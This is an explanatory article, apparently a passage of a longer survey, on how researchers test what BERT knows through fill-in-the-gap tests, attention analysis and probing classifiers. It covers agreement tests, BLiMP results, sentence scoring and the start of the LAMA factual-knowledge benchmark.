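# How researchers study what BERT knows: fill-in-the-gap tests, attention analysis and probing classifiers

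## What BERT computes and what each method reads from it

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers), which Google released in 2018, is a neural network that turns a text into vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, offered it as a general starting point for language tasks. Anyone could add one output layer to the trained network and train it a little further on their own labelled examples to get a working classifier or question-answering system. Versions made this way set records on eleven benchmark tasks.

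BERT is a masked language model, trained to predict words hidden from a text using the words on both sides of the gap. Nobody gave it a grammar or a list of facts, and a research field formed to study whether it learned something like them anyway and how to tell. BERT suited that field well because Google published the weights and the network is small enough for a university group to run and examine its internals.

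Most of this research used three methods, which read from different points in the same computation. In a fill-in-the-gap test (also called a cloze test), researchers hide a word and read the probabilities that BERT gives to candidate words. In attention analysis, they examine the weights BERT uses to mix information between positions in the text. A probe is a classifier that they train to predict a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's internal vectors while BERT itself stays frozen.

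### From text to vectors

BERT's input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed WordPiece vocabulary of about 30,000 entries. Common words have their own entries. The tokenizer splits rarer words into pieces, so "flightless" becomes "flight" and "##less", where the two hash signs mark a continuation. Three special tokens do not correspond to any word. [CLS] comes first in every input, and classification tasks use its final vector as a summary of the whole input. [SEP] marks the end of a segment, so one input can contain, for example, both a question and an answer. [MASK] marks the position of a missing word.

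Each token starts as the sum of three learned vectors, one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for the segment it belongs to. The resulting vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. BERT-base has 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer (144 in total), vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters. BERT-large has 24 layers, 16 heads per layer (384 in total), vectors of 1,024 numbers and 340 million parameters. The vector that a layer produces for a token is the token's representation at that layer. It depends on the rest of the text, so "bank" gets different representations beside "river" and beside "loan".

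The layers follow the Transformer, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, published for machine translation. Its central part is the attention head, a unit that mixes information between positions. From the vector at position $i$, a head computes three shorter vectors by multiplying with three learned matrices: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, each of 64 numbers in both sizes of BERT. The attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$ is

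$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{m} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

where $d_k = 64$ and the sum in the denominator runs over every position in the input, special tokens and position $i$ itself included. This step of exponentiating and normalising is the softmax function. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the dot products in a range where the network can still learn. The head's output at position $i$ is then a weighted sum of the value vectors:

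$$z_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

The attention weights from each position add up to one, so each weight is a share of the total. Suppose an input has eleven tokens, and at one position the scaled dot product is 2 for one token and 0 for the other ten. That token gets a weight of $e^2/(e^2+10)$, about 0.42, and each of the others gets about 0.06. How much the token changes the output also depends on its value vector, since a large weight on a short vector adds little.

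The layer joins the outputs of its attention heads end to end, multiplies them by another learned matrix and adds the result to the input vector. A feed-forward network (two matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function between them) then processes each position separately, and the layer adds the result to the network's input. After each addition, a step called layer normalization rescales the values. Since everything except attention works on one position at a time, information can move between words only through attention. In BERT, a position can receive information from the positions on both sides, while in the GPT models, which predict the next word, it can receive information only from those to its left.

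### Training on hidden words

Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words) and a collection of books (800 million words) for a million steps, or about 40 passes over the whole corpus. The main task was to recover hidden words. They picked 15% of the tokens in each input at random, replaced 80% of those with [MASK] and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. If "hairy" was picked in "my dog is hairy", the input usually became "my dog is [MASK]", sometimes became "my dog is apple", and sometimes stayed the same. In all three cases, BERT was trained to assign a high probability to "hairy".

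Training replaces 10% of the selected tokens with random ones and leaves another 10% unchanged, mainly because [MASK] never occurs in the texts that people later feed to a fine-tuned BERT. This also means that nothing in the input shows which ordinary words count towards the training loss. Devlin and colleagues argued that this forces the network to keep a contextual representation of every token. A researcher who examines the vector at an ordinary, visible word can therefore expect it to contain more than the word's identity.

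The second task was next-sentence prediction. Each training input contained two passages of text. Half the time the second passage followed the first in the source document ("the man went to the store", then "he bought a gallon of milk"), and otherwise it came from elsewhere in the corpus (a sentence about penguins). A classifier on the final [CLS] vector learned to tell the two cases apart with 97% to 98% accuracy. Training minimised the sum of the losses on the two tasks.

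To get from the last layer to a word, BERT uses a small block called the prediction head (no relation to attention heads). Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, set out its formula. Let $x$ be the last layer's vector at the [MASK] position. Then

$$x' = \mathrm{GELU}(x W_{\mathrm{FC}} + b_{\mathrm{FC}}), \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\mathrm{LN}(x')\, W_{\mathrm{emb}} + b_{\mathrm{last}}\right)$$

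GELU is a smooth nonlinear function, LN is layer normalization, and $W_{\mathrm{emb}}$ is the word embedding matrix, with one column for each token in the vocabulary. The network transforms the vector once more, takes its dot product with the embedding of every token, adds a constant for each token, and normalises the results to give $p$, a list of some 30,000 probabilities that add up to one.

### One sentence, one pass

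In the sentence "The keys to the cabinet [MASK] on the table", the right verb is "are", because the subject is "keys". A crude rule that matches the verb to the last noun before the gap, the singular "cabinet", gives "is". The two completed sentences form a minimal pair, meaning that they differ in one respect and only one is acceptable. *Schrödinger's Tree* (2021), a review of work on syntax in neural language models, treats this pair as a classic example.

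If each word is one token, the input has eleven positions, including [CLS] at the start and [SEP] at the end. The vector at [MASK] starts as the sum of the [MASK] embedding, a position embedding and a segment embedding, so it would be the same if the subject were "key". The information that the subject is plural has to come from other positions. It can come directly from "keys", if an attention head gives that position a large weight, or in stages. For example, a head in layer 3 might carry it from "keys" to "cabinet" or "the", and a head in layer 6 might carry it from there to [MASK]. After the twelfth layer, the prediction head turns the vector at [MASK] into probabilities.

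A fill-in-the-gap test reads two of those probabilities and asks whether $p(\text{are}) > p(\text{is})$. Both have the same denominator in the softmax, so it cancels, and the comparison comes down to a difference of scores:

$$\log \frac{p(\text{are})}{p(\text{is})} = \mathrm{LN}(x') \cdot (w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}) + (b_{\text{are}} - b_{\text{is}})$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the embedding and the constant for each word. If the difference is 1, "are" is about 2.7 times as probable as "is". Part of the difference does not depend on the sentence, because the constants $b$ and the bias vector added at the end of layer normalization are the same for every input. When Kobayashi and colleagues deleted that bias vector, BERT's average predictions moved away from the word frequencies of its training corpus. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are, rose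 from 0.20 to 0.39 in BERT-base. The prediction head therefore raises the scores of frequent words whatever the input, which can decide between two verbs when their scores are close. Separating this effect from sensitivity to the subject takes two sentences, because a fixed effect cannot favour both "are" after "keys" and "is" after "key". This is a good reason for the rule in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) that a model passes an agreement item only if the right verb form wins with both a singular and a plural subject.

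In attention analysis, researchers examine $\alpha_{ij}$, the attention weight from [MASK] (position $i$) to "keys" (position $j$). BERT-base has one such weight in each of its 144 heads. Each head produces a grid of 121 weights for this short sentence, which makes 17,424 across all heads, so researchers have to choose which heads to report or average over them. The weight from [MASK] to "keys" also covers only the direct route between them and excludes any information that reaches [MASK] through "cabinet" or "the".

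A probe reads the vector at "keys". The researcher collects many nouns in many sentences, runs each sentence through BERT, stores the 768 numbers at the noun from some layer, labels each noun singular or plural, and fits a classifier. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, used the simplest common kind:

$$p(\text{singular} \mid r) = \sigma(\theta \cdot r + b)$$

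where $r$ is the stored vector, $\theta$ and $b$ are what the classifier learns, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers then score the probe on nouns that it did not see in training.

Like the comparison of "are" and "is", this formula takes a dot product with a fixed direction and adds a constant. BERT learned the direction $w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}$ during training, and all its predictions about the two verbs depend on it. The researcher, however, fits $\theta$ afterwards, using labels that BERT never had, and BERT itself may never compute the dot product with $\theta$.

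### Prefers, encodes, uses

Saying that "BERT knows that verbs agree with their subjects" conflates three claims. BERT *prefers* the right verb form if it ranks that form above the wrong one. BERT *encodes* the subject's grammatical number if someone can recover it from the vectors. BERT *uses* the subject's number if changing that information would change its output.

Fill-in-the-gap tests directly support the claim about preference, because the probabilities are the model's own output, with no second model in between. They give much less evidence about how the preference arises. Changing "keys" to "key" and watching the verb change shows that the output depends on that word, but not which vectors carry the information or by what route. Lasri and colleagues choose their task on the argument that if a task is impossible without knowing the number of the subject, a model that does it well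 must be using that number somehow. This argument holds only if the task really is impossible without the number, and test sentences often leave other clues in place.

Probes support the claim about encoding, though researchers have long disputed how much of a probe's success comes from its own learning. The results also depend heavily on which vector is probed. Lasri and colleagues found that a linear probe recovers the number of a noun almost perfectly from the noun's own vector at every layer of BERT-base, including the embeddings that enter the first layer. This is unsurprising, because a word like "keys" is plural in any context and its embedding alone can reveal this. The vector at the masked verb is more informative, because [MASK] has no number of its own, so any information about number must have come from the surrounding words. The probe recovers none of this information at the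 start, more with each layer, and nearly all of it by the middle of the network.

Neither result shows that the model uses the information. Lasri and colleagues point out that a model cannot use information that its vectors do not hold, so recoverability is necessary for use, but it is not sufficient. They call an encoding "functional" if the model relies on it and "spurious" if only the probe does. The vector at "keys" might encode number as a by-product of something else, with no effect on the verb. Tenney and colleagues had made the same point in 2019, writing that "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used". They added that a probe's failure to find a pattern does not prove that the pattern is absent.

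Attention weights, unlike probes, are part of BERT's computation. A weight directly shows how large a share of the sum at [MASK] came from the value vector for "keys", in one head and for one input. The weight alone does not show what information that vector contained or whether later layers used it.

To support a claim that BERT uses certain information, a researcher has to run an intervention, which means changing something inside the model and measuring the effect on its output. Lasri and colleagues ran one on sentences of this kind, taken from Wikipedia for an agreement test that Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg built in 2016. They blocked attention from the masked verb to its subject and measured how often BERT-base still ranked the right verb form first. Blocking it in any single layer had almost no effect. Blocking it over a range of layers lowered accuracy by about 10 points. When they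 blocked attention to the subject from every token, accuracy fell by about 40 points. Most of the information about number therefore reaches the verb through other words, so the direct weight from [MASK] to "keys" doesn't reflect it and can be misleading.

### Where the grouping comes from and how common each method is

The division into three methods goes back to *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), the first survey of research on BERT, which covered more than 150 studies. Its account of what BERT knows opens with three popular approaches: filling gaps, analysing attention weights, and training classifiers on BERT's representations. Rogers and colleagues did not mean the list to be complete, and they also point to experiments that remove information from the model to find out what BERT relies on. Lasri and colleagues divide the field differently, into "diagnostic",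 "behavioral" and "causal" probing, with no separate category for attention analysis. Like many papers, they call any search for knowledge in a model "probing", whether or not it involves a classifier.

*Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models* (López-Otal, Gracia and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 160 studies from 2018 to October 2024, uses "probe" only for trained classifiers. Its table of methods lists 117 uses of probes, 58 of direct analysis of model components, 16 of methods that score how much each input word matters to the output, and 16 of methods that compare chosen examples. These add up to more than 160 because many papers combine methods. The running text gives 122 papers with probes, and the review does not explain the difference. BERT or one of its single-language variants appears in 122 of the studies, about three quarters. RoBERTa, a retrained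 relative of BERT, comes next with 39.

The category of 58 covers more than attention. It also includes work on individual neurons, feed-forward layers, the geometry of the vectors, and the effect of deleting parts of the network. López-Otal and colleagues left out every study that looks only at a model's outputs, which excludes most fill-in-the-gap tests, so their table cannot show that probes are more common than those tests. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) surveyed over 250 studies of this excluded kind, which treat English language models as black boxes, although many of them concern models that predict the next word.

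A newer review, *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), covers 337 articles on syntax that had appeared by the end of July 2025. It sorts them into behavioral studies, which look only at outputs, probing studies, and "mechanistic" studies of internal components, including attention. The three kinds have been fairly balanced over the years. BERT accounts for 30% of the results in the review's database, and 58% with its variants, even though newer work has moved towards models that predict the next word. The number of studies that train probes on BERT-like models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after an influential critique of probing. Only 19% of the work uses interventions, so most of the evidence in this literature is about what models prefer or encode.

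## Fill-in-the-gap tests of grammar and sentence meaning

Researchers turn the comparison of "are" with "is" into a test of grammar by repeating it on many minimal pairs, each time masking the word that differs. BERT passes a pair if it gives the acceptable word the higher probability. The score is the percentage of pairs it passes, and guessing gives 50%.

*Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Newman, Ang and colleagues, 2021) reports the probabilities that BERT-large gives to verbs in "The senators that the skater [MASK] are young". The missing verb should be singular because its subject is "skater", although the plural "senators" is nearby. BERT passes if it gives the singular form a higher probability than the plural. It passes with "meets" (0.20), which is about 4.2 times as probable as "meet" (0.048), and with "sees" (0.057) against "see" (0.019). It fails on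 another verb, giving "like" a higher probability than "likes". The usual version of this test tries the sentence with "like", "hate" and "love", and BERT gets two of the three right.

### Subject-verb agreement

Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, ran this procedure on BERT a few months after its release. Goldberg expected poor results because BERT gets word order only from its position embeddings, whereas LSTMs, the older networks used in such work, read a text word by word and track order directly. The tests reused three sets of sentences that other researchers had built for LSTMs.

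The first set of sentences came from Wikipedia. Each had one to four nouns between the subject and the verb, all opposite in number to the subject, so matching the verb to the last noun before it would always give the wrong answer. BERT-base chose the right verb form in 97% of the 24,031 sentences with one such noun and 97% of the 254 sentences with four. BERT-large scored 97% and 96% on the same two groups.

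A model could score well on real sentences by relying on familiar word combinations, such as "dogs" with "bark". The second set guards against this by using nonsense sentences. Gulordava and colleagues had made them by replacing each content word in real sentences with a random word of the same part of speech and inflection, which keeps the grammar intact but makes the meaning absurd. On 383 pairs of these sentences, BERT-base scored 83% and BERT-large 80%, compared with 74% for the original LSTM. The 97% score on Wikipedia sentences therefore probably depends partly on word associations, though nonsense is also unlike BERT's training text, which alone could lower accuracy. The set is of little use for studying the effect of distance between subject and verb, because only nine pairs have two intervening nouns.

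Goldberg's third set used pairs from *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, which Marvin and Linzen (2018) had generated from templates and also given to human participants. When a prepositional phrase came between the subject and verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet", BERT-base and the humans both scored 85%, while the LSTM scored 57%. BERT-base did worse than the humans when the verb was in a clause that was the object of another verb, as in "they said the author laughs" (83% against 93%). It also did worse on reflexive pronouns such as "himself" when a relative clause came between the pronoun and its antecedent (80% against 87%). BERT-large was often no better than BERT-base, and sometimes worse.

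The comparison with LSTMs is loose because BERT also receives the words after the gap, which can reveal the answer. In "the dogs [MASK] good pets", the plural "pets" points to "are" even without the subject. Goldberg removed the items with "is" and "are" from the first two sets for this reason. *Does BERT agree?* (2019) tested more kinds of agreement in more languages and had the same problem, since the article of a hidden French noun still shows whether the noun is singular or plural. The paper reported good results overall, though accuracy fell slightly as the distance and the number of distracting nouns grew.

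One [MASK] stands for one token, so the test works only if both candidate words are single entries in BERT's vocabulary. Goldberg discarded 680 Wikipedia sentences and 23,368 of the 152,300 template pairs for this reason. The discarded pairs involved verb forms such as "swims" and "admires". Because the vocabulary favours common words, the test leaves out many of the rarer verbs, on which BERT is weakest.

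### How much depends on the verb

Newman and colleagues measured this weakness by putting a long list of verbs into each template. Of 3,562 verbs, 980 had both forms in the vocabulary of the BERT-large version they tested (the one that distinguishes capital letters). They computed two scores, for two different claims. To find out whether BERT applies the agreement rule to any verb, they counted the share of verbs for which it ranks the right form first. To find out whether text sampled from BERT would be grammatical, they computed the share of probability that falls on right forms:

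$$\frac{\sum_{\ell} P(\ell_+ \mid c)}{\sum_{\ell} \left[P(\ell_+ \mid c) + P(\ell_- \mid c)\right]}$$

where $c$ is the sentence with its gap, and $\ell_+$ and $\ell_-$ are the right and wrong forms of verb $\ell$. In the skater sentence, "meets", "encounters" and "sees" have 0.314 between them and the three plural forms 0.090. Over these three verbs the second score is therefore 0.314/0.404, or 0.78, while the first is a perfect 1.

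For verbs in a clause that is the object of another verb, BERT-large scored 89% with the few verbs of the original test and 67% with the long list. It put 92% of the probability on correct forms. So BERT usually inflects verbs correctly when it gives them high probability, and makes many more mistakes with the rest. In sentences with an object relative clause, its accuracy was above 94% on verbs within the top 90% of its probability and below 80% on the least likely ones. A high score on a few common verbs is therefore good evidence of what BERT would write, but weaker evidence that it has a general rule.

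One cause of BERT's agreement errors is how often a verb appears in the training text. *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021) trained several BERT models from scratch to isolate the effect of how often each verb form occurred. It concluded that BERT behaves as if it applies the agreement rule in general but has trouble overriding a strong expectation of one form. This fits Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that BERT's prediction head raises the scores of frequent words in every sentence.

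### Commonsense and reversed roles

*What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019; journal version 2020) tested meaning rather than grammar. The items came from psycholinguistic experiments, and Ettinger knew what share of people had chosen each completion. BERT failed a test of negation. Two other tests examined whether it can work out what a sentence describes.

The commonsense test has 34 items of two sentences each. In one item, the first sentence describes a man catching a pass and scoring a touchdown, and the second is "There was nothing he enjoyed more than a good game of [MASK]". The expected word is "football", and the bad completions are "baseball" and "monopoly". The second sentence alone does not determine the answer, so BERT has to use the first.

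The role-reversal test has 88 sentences in 44 pairs, such as "the restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had [MASK]" and the same sentence with "customer" and "waitress" swapped. People complete the first with "served". Ettinger compared the probability BERT gave "served" in the two sentences. Because the word is the same in both, its frequency can't explain a difference in probability.

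| Test and model | Expected word ranked first | Expected word in top five | Good option more probable than bad | More probable by over 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, BERT-base | 23.5% | 52.9% | 73.5% | 44.1% |
| Commonsense, BERT-large | 35.3% | 52.9% | 79.4% | 58.8% |
| Reversed roles, BERT-base | 14.8% | 27.3% | 75.0% | 31.8% |
| Reversed roles, BERT-large | 13.6% | 37.5% | 86.4% | 43.2% |

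The gap between ranking and producing is widest in the last row. BERT-large gave the verb a higher probability in the right context 86.4% of the time, but its top prediction matched the usual human answer only 13.6% of the time. In the restaurant sentences, for example, its top prediction was "served" whether the waitress or the customer was doing the serving. It still passed the comparison, because the probability of "served" was 0.6 higher when the waitress was serving.

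The low figures for producing the expected word are partly due to the sentences, which often allow several good verbs. But even when at least a third of people gave the same verb, BERT-large ranked it among its top five only about half the time. Its preference for the right context in the role-reversal test was also weak. The share of people who gave the verb was on average 0.233 higher in the right context than in the wrong one, while the probability BERT-large gave the verb was at least 0.01 higher in fewer than half of the items.

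Ettinger also checked whether simpler cues could explain BERT's successes. Shuffling the words of the first sentence in the commonsense items cut BERT-large's first-choice accuracy from 35.3% to 17.4%, so word order mattered. Many of the items it still got right contained a telltale word such as "touchdown" or "checkmate". Without one, BERT's guesses tended to fit only the second sentence. When the first sentence said that a man wanted to cut lumber and the second that he asked to borrow his neighbour's [MASK], BERT proposed "car", "house", "room", "truck" and "apartment".

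With 34 items, each is worth about three percentage points. Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023), in *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, expanded the set of role-reversal sentences to 1,500 by generating more with GPT-3 and filtering them by hand. BERT-large's top-five accuracy fell from 37.5% to 21.5%. RoBERTa-large, the best model on the small set, fell from 55.7% to 26.1%. The larger set is much better for telling models apart, as the chance of detecting the difference between the top two rose from 0.26 to 0.72. It is less clear that it measures understanding better. Two people who completed a sample of the sentences barely agreed (a kappa of 0.07, where 0 is chance), and human answers matched the intended word only 10% of the time. Part of the drop must come from sentences that many different verbs could complete. Shivagunde and colleagues did not repeat the comparison of good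 and bad contexts, so the 86.4% figure still comes from 88 sentences.

### Scoring a whole sentence

Many contrasts between sentences cannot be tested with a single gap. "Which bikes is John fixing?" and "Which is John fixing bikes?" contain the same words in a different order, so there is no single word to hide. Researchers can calculate a sentence's probability with a model that predicts the next word, such as GPT-2, by multiplying the probability of each word given the words before it. This does not work for BERT, because it predicts each word from the words on both sides of it.

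Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, tested a substitute called the pseudo-log-likelihood. They made one copy of the sentence for each token, masked a different token in each copy, and added up the log probabilities of the hidden tokens:

$$\mathrm{PLL}(W) = \sum_{t=1}^{|W|} \log P(w_t \mid W_{\setminus t})$$

Here $W_{\setminus t}$ is the sentence $W$ without its token $t$. Scoring a ten-token sentence takes ten passes through BERT. The sentence with the higher sum counts as BERT's choice.

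The sum differs from the log probability of the sentence, as "San Francisco" shows. GPT-2 scores "San" at −7.7, because many words could begin a text, and "Francisco" after "San" at −0.9, for a total of −8.7. RoBERTa, which is also a masked language model, scores "San" before "Francisco" at −0.006 and "Francisco" after "San" at −1.0, for a total of about −1.0. Each half of the name makes the other easy to guess, and the sum does not reflect how rarely people mention the city. Salazar and colleagues saw this as an advantage for judging fluency, since it lowers the scores of rare but well-formed phrases less.

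The same effect distorts the score when the tokenizer splits a word into pieces. BERT's tokenizer splits "souvenir" into "so", "##uven" and "##ir", and BERT can easily predict any one of these pieces from the other two. Suppose it gives each piece a probability of 0.9 when it has the other two. The word then adds 3 × log 0.9, or about −0.3, to the sum of log probabilities, while a common one-token word with a probability of 0.01 adds −4.6. The rare word scores as far more predictable than the common one only because the tokenizer split it.

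Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, corrected this by masking, along with each piece, all later pieces of the same word:

$$\mathrm{PLL}_{\text{l2r}}(S) = \sum_{w} \sum_{t=1}^{|w|} \log P\left(s_{w,t} \mid S \text{ without } s_{w,t}, \ldots, s_{w,|w|}\right)$$

where $s_{w,t}$ is piece $t$ of word $w$ in sentence $S$. BERT must now predict "so" without "##uven" and "##ir". If that has a probability of 0.001 and the other two pieces stay at 0.9, the word adds −7.1. The rest of the sentence, on both sides, remains visible throughout.

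Kauf and Ivanova tried both formulas on simple sentences in which BERT's tokenizer split about a fifth of the words. Under the original formula, sentences with more tokens tended to score as more probable, when they should score as less probable. The correction restored the expected pattern and brought the scores closer to GPT-2's. They also tried masking every piece of the word at once, but this penalised split words too heavily. The corrected score still has other distortions. For example, BERT divides probability between close synonyms like "computer" and "laptop", which lowers the score of each, so Kauf and Ivanova recommend the score mainly for tightly matched sentences.

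### Results on BLiMP

The largest use of sentence scores has been on BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) generated its 67 sets of 1,000 English pairs from templates and a vocabulary of over 3,000 items, and grouped the sets into 12 phenomena. They asked 20 people to choose the better sentence in each of a sample of pairs. The majority choice agreed with the intended answer 96.4% of the time, and individual choices 88.6%.

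The table gives the scores that Kauf and Ivanova obtained with the corrected formula, next to the individual human figures.

| Phenomenon | Example (acceptable / unacceptable) | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive agreement | Many girls insulted themselves / herself | 97.1 | 96.8 | 98.0 | 97.5 |
| Argument structure | Rose wasn't disturbing / boasting Mark | 81.0 | 80.6 | 85.0 | 90.0 |
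| Binding | Carlos said that Lori helped him / himself | 82.3 | 81.9 | 80.0 | 87.3 |
| Control and raising | There was bound / unable to be a fish escaping | 81.9 | 84.8 | 86.8 | 83.9 |
| Determiner and noun | Rachelle had bought that chair / chairs | 98.4 | 97.8 | 98.3 | 92.2 |
| Ellipsis | one important book and … a few / one book and … a few important | 89.6 | 85.8 | 90.4 | 85.0 |
| Filler and gap | Brett knew what / that many waiters find | 83.0 | 84.0 | 89.1 | 86.9 |
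| Irregular forms | Aaron broke / broken the unicycle | 96.5 | 92.0 | 95.7 | 97.0 |
| Islands | Which bikes is John fixing? / Which is John fixing bikes? | 75.0 | 78.8 | 83.4 | 84.9 |
| Negative polarity | The truck has clearly / ever tipped over | 85.0 | 83.6 | 88.0 | 88.1 |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than / at most six guys | 69.8 | 71.7 | 70.3 | 86.6 |
| Subject and verb | These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla | 92.1 | 91.2 | 93.2 | 90.9 |
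| **Overall** | | **84.7** | **85.0** | **87.5** | **88.6** |

BERT matches or beats individual people on agreement between neighbouring words but falls well short of them on quantifiers. Using the original formula, Salazar and colleagues had obtained 84.2% for BERT-base and 84.8% for BERT-large, against 82.6% for a GPT-2 model of BERT-large's size that was trained on more text. They attributed BERT's advantage to its use of context on both sides of a word. In a sentence saying that pamphlets about Winston Churchill "have resembled those photographs", GPT-2 has to choose between "have" and "has" right after the singular name, while BERT can also use the words that follow.

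The correction changes BERT's BLiMP totals by half a point or less, presumably because the two sentences in a pair share most of their words, so any inflation affects both scores. It can still change which model ranks higher. When Kauf and Ivanova masked whole words, BERT-base moved ahead of BERT-large, with 83.1% against 82.6%, but differences this small are weak evidence about the models' knowledge of grammar.

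*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that the templates produce sentences with little structural variety and often implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues had already acknowledged that sentences like "Sam ran around some glaciers" occur, but argued that both members of a pair are equally implausible, so the difference in probability still comes from the grammar. This argument assumes that a small change in wording does not affect plausibility, an assumption that has since been disputed more generally.

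### Whether probability can measure grammaticality

A sentence can be improbable because it is ungrammatical or because it says something odd. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) compared these two causes in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*. They took 50 ordinary sentences, such as one about John craving a glass of "cold water", and changed the ending in four ways. "Cold beer" is merely less frequent, "water cold" is ungrammatical, "cold tears" is grammatical but strange, and "cold laptops" is grammatical but makes no sense. If low probability indicated bad grammar, a model should give "water cold" the lowest probability.

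All eight models tested gave senseless endings a lower probability than ungrammatical ones. Endings that were strange rather than senseless did not differ reliably from the ungrammatical ones in seven models, and were less probable in the eighth. Leivada and colleagues compare earlier work to an experiment that serves only salty and unsalted dishes and treats a look of disgust as a measure of salt, though diners might react the same way to too much oregano. Similarly, tests that contain only grammatical errors will show a link between probability and grammar, whatever the model is responding to.

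Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, defend the minimal pair with a model of how text arises. A writer has a message $m$ and usually expresses it grammatically, but with a small probability $\epsilon$ makes an error. For a grammatical sentence $s$ and an ungrammatical version $s'$ of the same message, their assumptions lead to

$$\log P(s) \approx \log P(m), \qquad \log P(s') \approx \log P(m) + \log \epsilon + \log A$$

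where $A$ depends on how many errors are possible and on which other messages lie one error away from $s'$. Subtracting one from the other removes the message and leaves $-\log \epsilon - \log A$, which is positive as long as errors are rare and $A$ is not large. The comparison then reflects grammar even if the message itself is bizarre.

The derivation assumes that $A$ is the same for every pair, and Hu and colleagues give an example where that fails. GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to the grammatical "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", which is one slip away from "The moon emerges", a sentence people say far more often. The result with the laptops has a similar explanation. "A glass of water cold" is a slip in a very ordinary message, whereas hardly anyone means to say that John craved a glass of cold laptops.

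Hu and colleagues tested their account on about 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs. As predicted, the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair rose and fell together, and larger differences in probability went with larger differences in human ratings. They also predicted that the link with human ratings would weaken as the two sentences diverged in meaning, which held in English but had no clear support in Chinese. Finally, as they expected, models that ranked about 80% of pairs correctly did much worse at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when the same kinds of sentences were pooled rather than paired. The best score ranked a randomly chosen grammatical sentence above a randomly chosen ungrammatical one no more than 75% of the time, where chance is 50%.

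Leivada and colleagues consider that failure decisive. They argue that people can judge a sentence without seeing its partner, and that a measure that works only after the researcher has ruled out every other difference cannot diagnose bad grammar. In a revised text responding to Hu and colleagues, they maintain this position but grant that models do give lower probabilities to ill-formed sentences. Hu and colleagues answer that a test has to suit what it tests, and that a model trained to predict text should not be expected to separate grammar from meaning in a single number. The two sides disagree more about what counts as measuring than about the data. Probability cannot classify an isolated sentence as grammatical, but a comparison within a well-matched pair can still show that a model is sensitive to a rule. The value of such a comparison depends mostly on how well the pair is matched,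 and comparing "cold water" with "cold laptops" does not test grammar.

Neither study included a masked language model, but the argument also applies to a single gap. When two sentences differ in one word, the ratio of their probabilities equals the ratio of the two words' probabilities in that context. So if BERT's predictions approximate how often people write each word there, comparing "are" with "is" compares the two sentences. The pseudo-log-likelihood lacks this justification because it adds up overlapping predictions, and it is used on BLiMP because it works well in practice.

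Some researchers have tried to make probability a usable measure for single sentences by adjusting it. A common adjustment subtracts from the sentence's log probability the log probability its words would have if drawn independently by frequency, then divides by the sentence's length. This was among the better scores that Hu and colleagues tried, but it stayed under the same ceiling of 75%. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) raises the possibility that grammaticality is itself a matter of degree, in which case such scores could predict how grammatical a sentence is without a sharp boundary. Other work looks for the boundary inside the model. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than probability does, and *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*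 (2026) describes a test of whether such probes merely detect probability.

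## Fill-in-the-gap tests of factual knowledge

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), the standard fill-in-the-gap test of factual knowledge, to find out whether BERT had learned facts from its training text. For example, the only answer LAMA accepts for "Dante was born in [MASK]" is "Florence", though thousands of words would be grammatical. If BERT had learned such facts, a language model might serve as a knowledge base, a database of facts that people otherwise have to fill by hand or with software that extracts facts from text.

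### How LAMA works

A fact in LAMA consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, born-in and Florence. For most relations, Petroni and colleagues wrote one template by hand, for example "[S] was born in [O]". They put the subject into the template, replaced the object with [MASK], and checked whether BERT gave the right object the highest probability. The score, precision at one, is the percentage of facts for which it did. They computed this score for each relation and averaged the results, so a relation with 200 facts counts as much as one with 1,000.

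As in the grammar tests, the answer has to be a single token. Petroni and colleagues compared BERT with models that have much larger vocabularies, so they let every model choose only from the roughly 21,000 tokens that all the vocabularies share. Otherwise, the models with more words to choose from would have found it harder to rank the right one first. Where a relation allows several right answers, as with the countries that border Greece, they removed the other right answers before ranking the one being tested.

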